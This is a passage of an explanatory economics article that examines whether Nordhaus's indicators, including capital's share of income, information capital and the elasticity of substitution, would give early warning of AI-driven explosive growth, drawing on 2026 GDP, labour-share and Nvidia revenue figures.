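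Output per hour differs from Nordhaus's total factor productivity because it also rises when workers get more equipment. If capital per hour grows by 3% and capital earns a third of income, output per hour rises by about 1% even if technology stands still. An investment boom should therefore raise output per hour, but it is still growing at an ordinary rate. One possible reason is that data centres under construction produce nothing yet and firms need time to reorganise around new software.

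Total output has grown faster. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026) attributed an upward revision in the growth figures to consumer spending and AI-driven business investment. But the 4.3% is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, and such rates often vary widely between quarters. The Foundation for American Innovation compared full-year growth with Kurzweil's expectation of at least 3.5% from about 2002. Up to 2024, only 2004 and 2021 exceeded 3.5%, and 2021 was a recovery from the pandemic recession.

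Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). Their share for the whole of 2026 is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

The remaining 50.4% includes sales taxes, import duties and everything that self-employed people earn from their own work, as well as capital's share. Nordhaus's two series for capital's share stay at or below 42% up to 2015, so much of the gap may come from different definitions. Putting 50.4% into his extrapolation would move the date from 2100 to 2089, but the earlier date wouldn't mean much.

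The fall in employees' share of gross income has several possible causes. Owners of AI systems may be taking income that workers used to earn. Higher import duties or wider profit margins would also lower the share, as would spending on chips that wear out quickly, because gross income includes depreciation.

Investment has changed most. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information-processing equipment at $0.5 trillion in 2024, less than 2% of GDP. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with about 93% coming from data centres, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026). Its worldwide data-centre sales were therefore running at about $430 billion a year, not far below total US spending on information-processing equipment two years earlier.

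Nordhaus's test uses the stock of information capital, which responds much less than yearly spending because computers wear out quickly. Suppose they lose a quarter of their value each year and the total capital stock equals three years' output. Spending 2% of GDP a year on computers then maintains a stock worth 8% of GDP, or just under 3% of all capital. Doubling the spending raises that share to just over 5%. For computers to make up 80% of all capital, the country would have to spend 60% of GDP on them every year.

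Information capital's share of income would therefore be a better indicator. If investors want a 6% return, a dollar of buildings that loses 3% of its value a year has to earn 9 cents a year, and a dollar of computers that loses 25% has to earn 31 cents. So computers could become very important to the economy while making up a small part of the capital stock. A spending boom mostly reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

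### Would a sudden change give any warning?

In an online discussion of the Nordhaus article, one critic objects that self-improving AI would matter only after it crossed some threshold, so its effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data". Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from their model, in which robots become worth building as wages rise. They think rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably arrive at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent".

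Nordhaus's 2017 draft gives an example of a threshold. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none. Data from the first change wouldn't reveal when the second would come.

In the robot model, σ, growth and capital's share all stay constant until robots are worth building, so Nordhaus's tests would give no warning of that threshold. Once owners start building robots, capital's share rises, which gives some warning of faster growth to come. How quickly this happens depends on how fast robots improve. If the labour a robot supplies rises by 10% a year, capital's share at first rises by nearly 3 points a year and reaches almost half within five years. Growth passes 20% about 18 years after that. If robots never improve, capital's share at first rises by about 0.44 points a year, almost exactly the rate Nordhaus measured, and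 growth takes 160 years to pass 20%.

The usual reply to the critics is that Nordhaus tests for and rejects only a gradual approach to a singularity. His own model shows what such an approach would look like. These figures are for the example economy with σ = 1.25.

| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Capital's share of income | 33% | 40% | 47% | 56% | 76% |

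An economy on this path would give decades of warning. If yearly growth typically strays 2 percentage points from its trend, an economist would need about 20 years of data to be confident that growth was accelerating. Growth would then take another 30 years to reach 20%.

The tests reject a gradual acceleration that is already well advanced, but they can't rule out one in its early stages. If only information capital improves rapidly and it starts with 4% of income, its share at first rises by just 0.1 percentage points a year, which is too little to notice in national data.

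In other models, an approaching explosion is even harder to detect. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, an economy that eventually explodes looks the same for about 75 years as one that doesn't. Farboodi and colleagues show that accumulating data and capital together can produce an explosion even when accumulating either alone would produce only finite growth. This doesn't require capital and labour to be gross substitutes, so an economist could keep finding σ below one while the conditions for an explosion developed.

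The answer also depends on the period studied. In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson notes that growth in income per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, but that growth in total world output has accelerated greatly over 10,000 years. He attributes both to population. For most of history, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas and more output. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. If machines could do people's work, more output could again pay for more labour, so the past 150 years may be a poor guide to future growth. But the long record doesn't show that machines will be able to do that work.

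The next table sets out what each of the six indicators could detect and what it could miss.

| Indicator | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Firms replacing workers more easily with existing technology | A jump when a new machine becomes worth building |
| Productivity growth | An acceleration already under way | Its cause, and the value of free services |
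| Capital's share of income | Income moving from workers to owners | Whether machines, housing or profit margins are responsible |
| Capital-output ratio | Better machines accumulating faster than output | Improvements that official prices leave out |
| Information capital's share | Firms moving investment into computing | Whether computers replace workers or other equipment |
| Productivity outside information technology | Computers improving faster than statistics suggest | Gains that go directly to consumers |

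A change that begins in one sector may also not show up in national totals. Nordhaus looked at the armed forces, which have strong reasons to replace people in combat, and found that pay had slightly increased as a share of US defence spending over two decades. A similar check on customer service or programming could detect workers being replaced there long before this affected national income.

To anticipate a threshold, economists would have to track the cost of machines that could do a worker's whole job. The $1.2 million robot in the earlier example would leave all six indicators unchanged for the 35 years before it became worth building. Anyone who knew its price, and knew that it could do the whole job, could predict when that would happen.
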